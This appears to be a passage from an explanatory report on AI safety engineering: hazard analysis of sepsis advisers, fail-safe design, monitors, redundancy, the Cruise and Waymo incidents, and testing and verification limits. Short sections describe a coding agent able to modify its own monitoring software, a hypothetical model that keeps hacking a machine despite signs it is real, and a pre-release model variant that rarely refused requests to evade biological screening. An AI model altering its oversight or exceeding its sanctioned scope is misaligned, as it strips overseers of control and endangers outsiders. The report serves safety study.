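The count also depends on whether the four definitions identify real mistakes. The patient's blood pressure was very low at 29,089 decision points, and by the study's definition clinicians acted dangerously at 54% of them. Some of these decisions may have been sound. Festor and colleagues found that the patients involved tended to have less organ failure, and they suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the system scored better partly because it followed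 the definition in cases where doctors had good reason not to.

Other researchers have found hazards that neither list contains. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) relays a warning from Jeter and colleagues that models trained in this way may recommend dangerous treatments for the most severely ill. Common treatments for those patients have consistently poor results in the records because so many of the patients die. A rare treatment given to a few patients who happened to survive can look much better than it is. The four-hour step may be another hazard. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a simulated trial in which models trained on a fixed schedule adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular intervals. Standard tests on past records can't detect this weakness if researchers have divided those records into the same fixed steps.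 An analyst working through the "wrong timing" row of an STPA table would have reason to check for it.

None of this evidence shows what happens to patients when doctors follow the advice. Imperial College London's announcement of the system, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, set out a plan to trial it in UK hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a passive evaluation in a working environment. A further observational study, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), was to run the system in real time with about 64 participants and finish in June 2023, but its registry entry was last updated that February and lists its status as unknown. Festor and colleagues call the first version a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stands. A review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes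 that most of the evidence on AI-guided sepsis care in general still comes from old records.

### Why product teams seldom do it

The sepsis studies had safety engineers on the team, which is unusual. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic approached 37 people through personal connections and interviewed eight for half an hour each. Four worked in industry, three advised companies, and one taught software engineering for AI. They reported that formal hazard analysis happens mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, teams often skip it because it takes time, nobody rewards it, and they aren't sure how to do it well.

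The speed of software development makes this worse. One interviewee devised a new method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Another said that teams have to start again as soon as they finish reviewing a system. Those who did the analysis tracked hazards in spreadsheets, which made it hard to connect a hazard with later design changes. One team left its designer out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", which was a poor choice because the scenarios so often involve people misreading a screen.

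The most important finding for accountability is that organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards "to avoid culpability". A company that writes down a danger and ships the product anyway has created evidence against itself. Two interviewees asked to see the questions in advance to make sure they had approval to discuss the subject, and Martelaro and colleagues suspect that fear of liability also kept others from taking part. If so, the people who declined may have had the most to hide, or they may only have had the most cautious lawyers. Eight interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The incentive to avoid looking would weaken if courts and regulators treated a failure to look as a fault in its own right. One company in the interviews encouraged employees to look for hazards by paying a bonus to anyone who had reported a possible failure that later occurred.

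Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA suits machine learning products by applying it to three. The first was a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts sepsis in premature babies. The second was a reinforcement learning system, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in the loop. The third was the use of image generators to draw storyboards for videos. The amount of information the researchers needed varied widely. For the sepsis model, they relied on a preliminary meeting with its developers and a published paper. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

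They found that the steps of STPA carried over, but that analysts had to adapt them for systems that are opaque, act with more autonomy, or produce outputs that are harder to judge. Losses were also harder to agree on, because people disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator in a way they don't about an aircraft crash. The three cases show that researchers with time and access can do the analysis, but not that a product team with a deadline would. The eight months of meetings may be more than such a team would spend.

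### When the component has no fixed function

The AI Clinician has 750 states and recommends one combination of doses for each, so in principle a doctor could read all the advice it can give. An analyst can't go through a general-purpose model's outputs one by one and ask when each would be unsafe. The same model may write code, answer medical questions and operate a company's computers, and its developers don't know in advance what instructions it will receive.

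Recent hazard analyses define the setting in which an AI system is used instead of defining its function. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code internally. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Many of the hazards it identifies concern the relation between the model and its surroundings, such as safeguards that do not match what the deployed model can do. A company can create this mismatch by installing a more capable model without changing its safeguards.

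Barrett and colleagues note that an AI system can be a controller and a controlled process at the same time. A coding agent controls the code, while its developers try to control the agent through training, permissions and monitoring. If the code it edits includes the monitoring software, the agent can change part of the system meant to control it. They provide prompts to help analysts find such causes of harm, but so far their framework covers only simple arrangements and does not fully address groups of AI agents or systems that modify their own training.

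Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in what companies publish about their safety arrangements. They found detailed accounts of access controls and monitoring but much less about who sets the policies behind them. The public documents named nobody responsible for maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, or pausing or restricting a deployment. They did name someone who could temporarily widen a deployment before an audit. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public material and acknowledge that companies may well have people in these roles without saying so. Still, outsiders can't tell from those documents who should have stopped a deployment.

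A hazard can come partly from how a test is set up and partly from what the model does. Suppose a company is testing how well a model can hack and tells the model that the exercise is a simulation, but an engineer has mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The model breaks into a machine that belongs to an outside business, and continues with the task despite encountering signs that the machine is real.

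A team looking for broken parts would find the misconfiguration and might stop there. STPA treats an attack on a target machine as safe inside a closed network and unsafe outside it, so the analyst also has to ask why the attack went ahead outside one. The set-up gave the model false information about its environment. The model then received feedback that could have corrected the error, but gave it too little weight.

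Each cause needs its own constraint. Before a test begins, the team running it must confirm from inside the test environment that the environment cannot reach the internet. The people who train the model must teach it to stop and report when it finds signs that a target is real. Fixing only the network would leave a model that might ignore similar evidence in ordinary use, when nobody has closed off the network. Training alone is not enough either, because strangers' computers would then be protected only by the model's judgement, which proved unreliable in this case.

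### Foreseen hazards and missing ones

Once a team has written down a hazard, its members can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen it. Since Jia and colleagues published their analysis, nobody who builds a similar sepsis adviser can say so either, because a competent developer should know that such models may recommend abrupt changes in dose. For this hazard, a three-row table contains the knowledge that Matthias thought learning machines made impossible to obtain.

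Rismani and colleagues say that STPA creates traceable chains between a harm and the people able to reduce it, because each constraint can be traced back through a scenario and a command to a particular controller. Someone still has to name the person at the end of each chain. Jia and colleagues assigned each of their requirements to a stage of work, either model design or model development. That is enough for a research paper, but a hospital would need to know who checks the rate of abrupt changes after each retraining and who can withdraw the program if the rate rises.

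No method can show that its list of hazards is complete. The two sepsis studies examined closely related systems and shared two authors, but they covered different hazards. Jia and colleagues included abrupt changes. A year later, Festor and colleagues tested for four dangerous decisions, all of which involved giving too much or too little. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Even two teams that produced identical lists might have overlooked the same hazard.

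When a hazard missing from the list injures someone, investigators have to decide whether a competent team would have found it. They can read who took part in the analysis, which guide words the team used and where it stopped. In the York and Bradford study, an intensive care doctor took part but no nurse did, although nurses make most of the adjustments at the bedside. The team also dropped the guide word "early" and recorded its reason. Whether those choices were reasonable is open to argument, but investigators can ask the people who made them.

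## How can an AI system be built to fail safely?

Since no list of hazards is complete, engineers also prepare for failures they did not predict. Fail-safe design brings a system to a state of acceptable risk when a part fails or the system meets a situation it cannot handle. For example, a mechanical railway signal has a weight that returns its arm to "stop" if the control wire breaks. This works because a waiting train is usually in little danger, but many AI systems have no state that is as reliably safe.

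### Limits on where a system works and what it may do

The simplest precaution is to narrow the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Burton and colleagues describe self-driving systems that operate only in parts of a city for which their developers have detailed maps and test data. The maker of the hypothetical blood-thinner dosing program could similarly exclude patients with poor kidney function. But this works only if someone or something detects when a patient's kidney function falls too low. If the last kidney test is two days old, the program may keep dosing a patient whose kidneys failed overnight.

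A narrower domain also protects only against conditions that someone has thought to exclude. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) explains that the car safety standard ISO 21448 separates known triggering conditions, which expose a limitation engineers already understand, from unknown ones. Restrictions can deal with known conditions, but the paper argues that a system needs resilience, the ability to absorb events that nobody foresaw, to handle unknown ones.

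A hard limit caps what a system can do, whatever its learned component recommends. Trading firms, for example, cap orders this way. An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met. An infusion pump, for instance, might not start until a nurse enters a kidney test result from the past 12 hours. Engineers can check both safeguards with ordinary methods because neither depends on what the model learned.

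A limit can still be wrong for a particular patient. Clinicians in the York and Bradford sepsis study occasionally made very large changes in vasopressor dose themselves. Some may have been responding to emergencies, and a limit that blocked all such changes could have caused harm. Requiring a doctor to confirm large changes instead would be slower but would leave the treatment available.

A learned component can also abstain, by giving no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. This helps only if the component is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, and a model can have high confidence in a wrong answer about an unfamiliar input. When the component abstains, a person or another system must be able to handle the case in time.

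### Monitors that can overrule the model

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks a system's outputs and can block or replace them. In the simplex pattern, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs the system in normal conditions while a simple, well-tested one stands by. A switching rule transfers control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state that controller could not recover from. In the doer-checker pattern, a learned component (the "doer") proposes each action, and a checker uses fixed rules to accept or reject it.

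The mathematics of braking shows how a switching rule works. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

At 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The learned planner can have control while the road is clear for more than 50 metres. When the clear distance falls to 50 metres, the simple controller brakes. Engineers can check this rule without understanding how the planner makes its choices.

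The rule is reliable only when its assumptions hold. On a wet road where the car can manage only half that deceleration, it needs 90 metres to stop, so a monitor set for dry roads would brake 40 metres too late. The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If it relies on the same learned vision system as the planner, neither will respond to an obstacle that the vision system misses.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

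Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors, or channels, each of which misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in a million cases:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

If 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as glare, shared causes produce 50 double misses per million obstacles (0.05 × 0.001). The remaining misses coincide by chance about 0.9 times per million ((0.95 × 0.001)²). The total is about 51 per million, roughly 50 times the one per million expected if all misses were independent. Adding a third channel exposed to the same cause would only reduce the total from 51 to 50, while halving the overlap would reduce it to 26.

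Models trained on similar data are likely to make some of the same errors. If a dataset contains few people lying in the road, every model trained on it has little chance to learn what they look like. Models can also learn the same labelling mistakes, and some inputs are hard for any model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them with different designs. These results are for text, so they don't give a figure for cars, but they are a good reason not to assume by default that models fail independently.

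Separately built systems can fail on the same inputs, a problem that predates machine learning. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Carmakers try to reduce shared failures by combining cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, because each has different weaknesses. Burton and colleagues note that this adds many components and raises the cost.

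Designers must also decide what the car does when its channels disagree. The table assumes that each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000, raises one false alarm per 1,000 clear stretches of road, and shares 5% of each kind of error with the others.

| The car stops if | Obstacles missed, per million | Needless stops, per million clear stretches |
|---|---|---|
| its only channel reports an obstacle | 1,000 | 1,000 |
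| either of two channels does | 51 | 1,949 |
| both of two channels do | 1,949 | 51 |
| at least two of three channels do | 53 | 53 |

A hypothetical car meets one real obstacle and 1,000 clear stretches a day. With one channel, it misses an obstacle about every three years and stops needlessly once a day. If it stops whenever either of two channels reports something, it misses one every 54 years but makes about two needless stops a day, any of which could cause a rear-end collision. A third channel reduces needless stops to one every 19 days and keeps misses almost as rare.

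The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known recent case of missing redundancy. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but a flight control function called MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor reported too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. False readings made it do this repeatedly on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

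Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. Comparing two sensors can't identify which one is wrong, but this isn't necessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A driverless car whose sensors disagree can't switch off its vision and keep driving.

### When pulling over causes the injury

A driverless car needs a planned fallback state, usually a stop, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term overstates the requirement, because the engineering document that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it.

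On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco beside a Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian who had stopped in its lane, threw her into the Cruise car's path and drove off. The Cruise car hit her at almost 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was severely injured.

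The car was carrying out its fallback. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided after each collision whether to pull over or stay still, based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It mistook this collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over.

Koopman worked from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineers. The engineers identified no hardware or software failure. The car's body partly hid the woman from its lidar, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. The engineers accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

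A simple check on whether the wheels were moving as expected limited the harm. The software might have continued the manoeuvre for up to 100 feet, but one of the wheels began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. The car detected the problem and stopped, although it never recognised that a person was there. Its learned components had lost track of her, but the wheel check did not depend on identifying her.

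Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote staff is justified. He suggests that Cruise may have preferred to move its cars quickly because the public had heavily criticised them for stopping and blocking traffic.

Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so road tests would be unlikely to reveal the problem. But an STPA team could have listed "pulls over while a person is under the car" in the table of unsafe control actions without knowing how often it would happen. Cruise already kept its cars still after some collisions, so its engineers understood that moving could be wrong. But the choice depended on a classification that could be mistaken, and the car acted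 on it before anyone could check. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and issued an update that would have kept the car still.

The official response focused on what Cruise had told regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one reason was the department's statement that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also omitted the dragging. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, the company paid $1.5 million and agreed to report regularly on its software, traffic violations and safety measures. That November, it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and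 accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise would avoid prosecution if it complied with the terms for three years.

SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports that California's utilities commission fined Cruise a further $112,500 over the incident and that the woman received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. The settlement suggests that she did not face a liability gap. But neither federal penalty was for the decision to let a car move by itself after hitting someone. The recall corrected that decision but did not identify who had made it.

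### When stopping causes the delay

Staying still can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car that was unsure would hold off and ask a remote worker to confirm that it could go.

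Waymo (2026) told the state utilities commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and that some cars waited at intersections for an answer. It suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

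Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes a remote worker one minute. Fourteen workers can just keep up, so a company with 20 has some to spare. Then a blackout makes every car ask for help after each ten minutes of driving. Twenty workers can answer only 20 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 40 minutes and spends 30 of those minutes waiting. As with the two obstacle detectors, the plan assumed that failures would be separate, but they had a shared cause.

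The consequences depended on where the cars stopped. One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Others obstructed crews responding to a building fire and to the substation itself. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, but says the effects of the cars and the blackout are hard to separate.

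Some of the cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS), clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent. A hazard analysis of a single car could miss this problem.

Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests for remote help. It says an alert also warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. These changes address a cause of overload that is now known, but an earthquake could overload the remote staff in some other way. Problems with the hotline had also appeared earlier. The city says that in June 2025 dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, and that Waymo acted only after the mayor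 sent a text message.

Regulators have since pressed companies to keep roads clear. In July 2026 NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). California can now order driverless cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Another state rule will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

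These rules respond to a real harm, but they also give companies a reason to move a stopped car rather than leave it in place, as public criticism may have done at Cruise. Thirty minutes is ample time for a remote worker to check whether anyone is under a car, but two minutes may be too short if hundreds of cars need help at once. Companies therefore need enough staff to check each car before moving it and still clear the road in time.

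### Medicine often has no safe "off"

A car can stop where it harms nobody, but for many patients, stopping treatment is itself dangerous. If the blood thinner program shuts down and the pump stops, a patient with a mechanical heart valve may develop a clot. A person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin, so automated insulin pumps typically return to a preset background rate when they lose the signal from the glucose sensor.

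The dosing program's designers could choose from several fallbacks. Stopping the infusion is right for a patient who is bleeding but may be wrong for one with an artificial heart valve. Continuing the last dose avoids an abrupt change, but for the woman with failing kidneys the last dose was the problem. A standard dose adjusted for kidney function is safer for her if her kidney test is recent. No single default suits all three patients, so the fallback has to depend on some information about the patient.

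The fallback state also has to remain safe until help arrives. A pump that stops delivering norepinephrine and calls a doctor is not in a safe state if the doctor takes ten minutes to come, because the drug wears off so quickly. Other drugs allow more time. Designers can compare how long the patient can tolerate the fallback with how long staff take to respond on a busy night. The same comparison would have exposed the weakness in Waymo's plan, since a car waiting at an intersection may be acceptable for one minute but not for 40.

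For a system that only gives advice, such as the AI Clinician, the natural fallback is to give none. Treatment then depends on a doctor noticing that the advice has stopped and still being ready to decide without it.

### Someone chose the limit

Anyone can read a rule that caps a dose at a certain level, and investigators can ask who chose the limit, what evidence they had and which alternatives they rejected.

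The person who sets a limit must also answer for what it prevents the system from doing. Suppose a lower cap on blood thinner doses would prevent ten serious bleeds a year but give four other patients too little of the drug, and those four develop clots. The cap may well be justified, but those patients are entitled to an explanation too. The same applies to a car that will not drive in heavy rain and leaves a passenger without a way home. Burton and colleagues expect developers to relax such restrictions as evidence accumulates, and each relaxation needs its own justification.

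A limit can also become unsuitable even if nobody changes it. Waymo says it set its rules for confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment and is now refining them to match its current scale. Those rules may have been sensible for a small fleet, but as the fleet grew, someone needed to be responsible for checking whether the remote staff could still cope if most of the cars asked for help at once. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that companies update as their fleets expand.

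Outsiders can't assess such a plan without knowing how it works. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, how long its stranded cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity to respond, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Waymo's engineers may have good reasons for their staffing level, but the city's dispatchers can't check whether it would be enough in the next blackout.

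## What can testing and proof show about a learned system?

Outsiders who can't see how a system works usually judge it by its record, such as the number of miles it has driven or patients it has assessed without a failure. A clean record is evidence of safety, but only up to a limit that anyone can calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

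(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, but any rate below the bound is reasonably consistent with a failure-free test.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the company would have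 to observe about 96 deaths.

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Demonstrating safety by testing also gets harder as cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. Waymo's fleet has since driven far enough to make comparing injury rates practical.

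The same rule applies to medicine. Suppose a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans makes no errors in a test on 3,000 patients. The upper bound on its error rate is 3/3,000, or one error in 1,000 patients. But most of the 3,000 had no bleed to miss, so the upper bound on the share of bleeds it misses is higher.

| Patients in the test | Number, all read correctly | Upper bound on the error rate |
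|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Those with a bleed | 150 | 2% |
| Those with a bleed, scanned on an older machine | 30 | 10% |
| Children with a bleed | 0 | No information |

Suppose a program for detecting bleeds is tested on scans from 3,000 patients, including 30 with bleeds who were scanned on an older machine. A program that missed one bleed in ten on that machine would still get all 30 right about once in 24 attempts. If it also got the other scans right, its maker could truthfully advertise a perfect score on 3,000 patients, but a hospital that still used the older machine would learn very little from that score.

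### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the test cases come from the same population as the cases in use, and that the system doesn't change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message from the computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that Kalra and Paddock assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini agrees that their conclusion holds when the only evidence of safety is distance driven without an accident.

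Trials are often less independent than they look. If the 3,000 scans came from 300 patients with ten scans each, a program that read one of a patient's scans correctly would probably read the other nine correctly too. The test would provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, and the bound would rise towards 1%. The same problem arises when a car drives its test miles along the same sunny streets every day.

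A model's error rate can rise sharply when it is used on a different population from the one it was trained on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that researchers trained to read German road signs. It was right about 96% of German signs, 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed foreign signs with no German equivalent. Its error rate on Chinese signs was about five times its rate on German ones. This is one reason for a hospital to test a model it has bought on its own patients before relying on it.

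Software updates break the third assumption because, strictly, every new version starts with no record. If Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars received new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. A month without a death would show only that the death rate was probably below 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. Engineers can carry evidence over from an earlier version, but only if they have reason to believe the update didn't change the relevant behaviour.

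A learned system can change in the weeks between testing and release. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early variant, with its external biological filters switched off, refused requests for help in evading screening only rarely, and less often than earlier models tested in the same way. SecureBio reported the problem, and an updated variant refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The retest was needed because neither the results for GPT-6 Astra nor those for the October variant would have described the model that OpenAI released on 17 November.

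### Testing the rare cases on purpose

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other kinds of evidence, and GlobalSpec lists simulators, scenario tests and pilot studies among their suggestions. In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a dangerous situation and run it thousands of times in simulation or on a closed track, varying details such as speed, distance and light. They don't have to wait for the situation to occur on the road.

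Simulating rare collisions can save an enormous amount of road testing. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, could occur as often as once in 10 million miles. Suppose its engineers had simulated 10,000 varied versions of that collision and the car had stayed still in all of them. The upper bound on its rate of wrong moves would be three per 10,000 such collisions, or three per 100 billion miles. Road testing alone would need 100 billion miles without a wrong move to support the same claim.

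This figure depends on the simulator. In the real crash, the car's body partly hid the woman from the lidar. The car could have passed 10,000 tests in a simulator that left out this blind spot. Engineers therefore have to compare simulated sensor readings with real ones, which is hardest for the rare events that they can't easily stage.

It also depends on someone having thought of the scenario. The car safety standard ISO 21448 requires makers to argue that the conditions they don't know about are acceptably rare. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard offers no guidance on setting a number for "acceptably rare", and they expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex system.

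A method that I.J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type. If a fleet records 10,000 unusual events, engineers sort them into types, and 50 of the types occur only once, the estimate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. This gives the maker some basis for deciding whether to keep looking for new types, but not for judging how dangerous a new type would be.

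After each change, engineers do regression testing, which means repeating the old tests to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. With learned components, an improved total score can hide new failures. Suppose version 1 of the brain scan program fails 100 of 10,000 test cases and version 2 fails 80. Of those 80 failures, 30 may be cases that version 1 got right, and all 30 may come from one type of scanner. Retraining adjusts many weights at once, so changes that improve results for one group of cases can cause errors in another.

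A careful team therefore lists every case that has changed from right to wrong and has someone decide whether the improvements justify the new errors. It also adds new test cases, because developers who use the same test set for years end up tuning the system to it. Even then, passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a repair works. Waymo has released a software fix that did not correct the fault it was meant to fix.

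### Proving a property for every input

Testing checks a system's behaviour on a sample of inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, even when there are infinitely many.

Consider an invented network, far smaller than any real one, that decides how much to change a dose. Its inputs are a patient's latest blood test, a, and the one before it, b, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two neurons of the most common kind, called ReLU, which output zero whenever their sum is negative:

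h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

size of change = h₁ + h₂

The safety requirement is that the change never exceeds 1.5 units. A quick method is to bound each neuron separately. Since a − b can't exceed 1, neither can h₁, and the same goes for h₂. Adding the two bounds gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the requirement.

But the two neurons can't both be active at once. If a is at least as large as b, h₂ is zero and the change is at most 1. If b is larger, h₁ is zero and the change is again at most 1. These two cases cover every pair of blood tests, so the requirement holds for all of them. If the limit had been 0.8, the same search would have produced a counterexample, such as a = 1 and b = 0, which the engineers could run through the network to confirm the fault.

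Real tools also combine quick bounds with splitting into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Most of the field's progress has come from tighter bounds, which let a tool rule out huge groups of cases at once.

Networks of this size first became a standard challenge through ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks to give the system's turn advice. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Researchers set out to prove ten properties, one of which is that a network must not advise "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties are checked on all 45 networks and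 the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

### What the tools can handle now

Thirteen tools took part in that competition, compared with seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). They faced 3,618 problems. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. Some were transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but their designers had shrunk them to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

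The competition's hardest image problems show how demanding a proof can be. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to make proofs about them easier. A verifier tried to prove that no small change to an image's brightness values, which range from 0 to 255, would alter the network's answer. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet is a harder set with 200 classes.

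| Images and largest change allowed | Network | Right on the original images | Right, with stability proved | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 84% | 66% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wider | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57% | 35% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41% | 28% | 2% |

A change of two steps is less than 1% of the brightness range, and few people would notice it. Eight steps is still only about 3% of the range, but the networks trained to withstand it lost more than a quarter of their accuracy on the original images. The wider network was slightly more accurate than the standard one but had twice as many undecided cases, so its lower proved score doesn't show that it is less stable.

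Verification tools can also be wrong. Most treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold on the real machine. The tools also contain bugs, like other software. The organisers therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one, and they include some problems with hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly declare a property proved.

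A correct proof about a network may not cover the larger system the network is part of. The ACAS Xu property concerns the network's advice, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how fast each one turns and what the other does. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for such closed-loop problems, in which the tools must follow a network's outputs through the physical system and back to its inputs. One set of problems in the main competition also builds the physics into the network to be checked, but its control tasks have only two to six variables, far fewer than driving a car in city traffic involves.

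### Why a proof about an image is not a proof about pedestrians

A typical proof for a vision network starts from one test image, x₀, and a small number, ε. It establishes that

if no pixel of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, the network gives x and x₀ the same label.

This is called local robustness. It is useful against attackers who alter images slightly to cause errors. But a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image has perfect local robustness, because its output never changes. The proof is useful only if the output for x₀ was correct, and then only for images almost identical to x₀.

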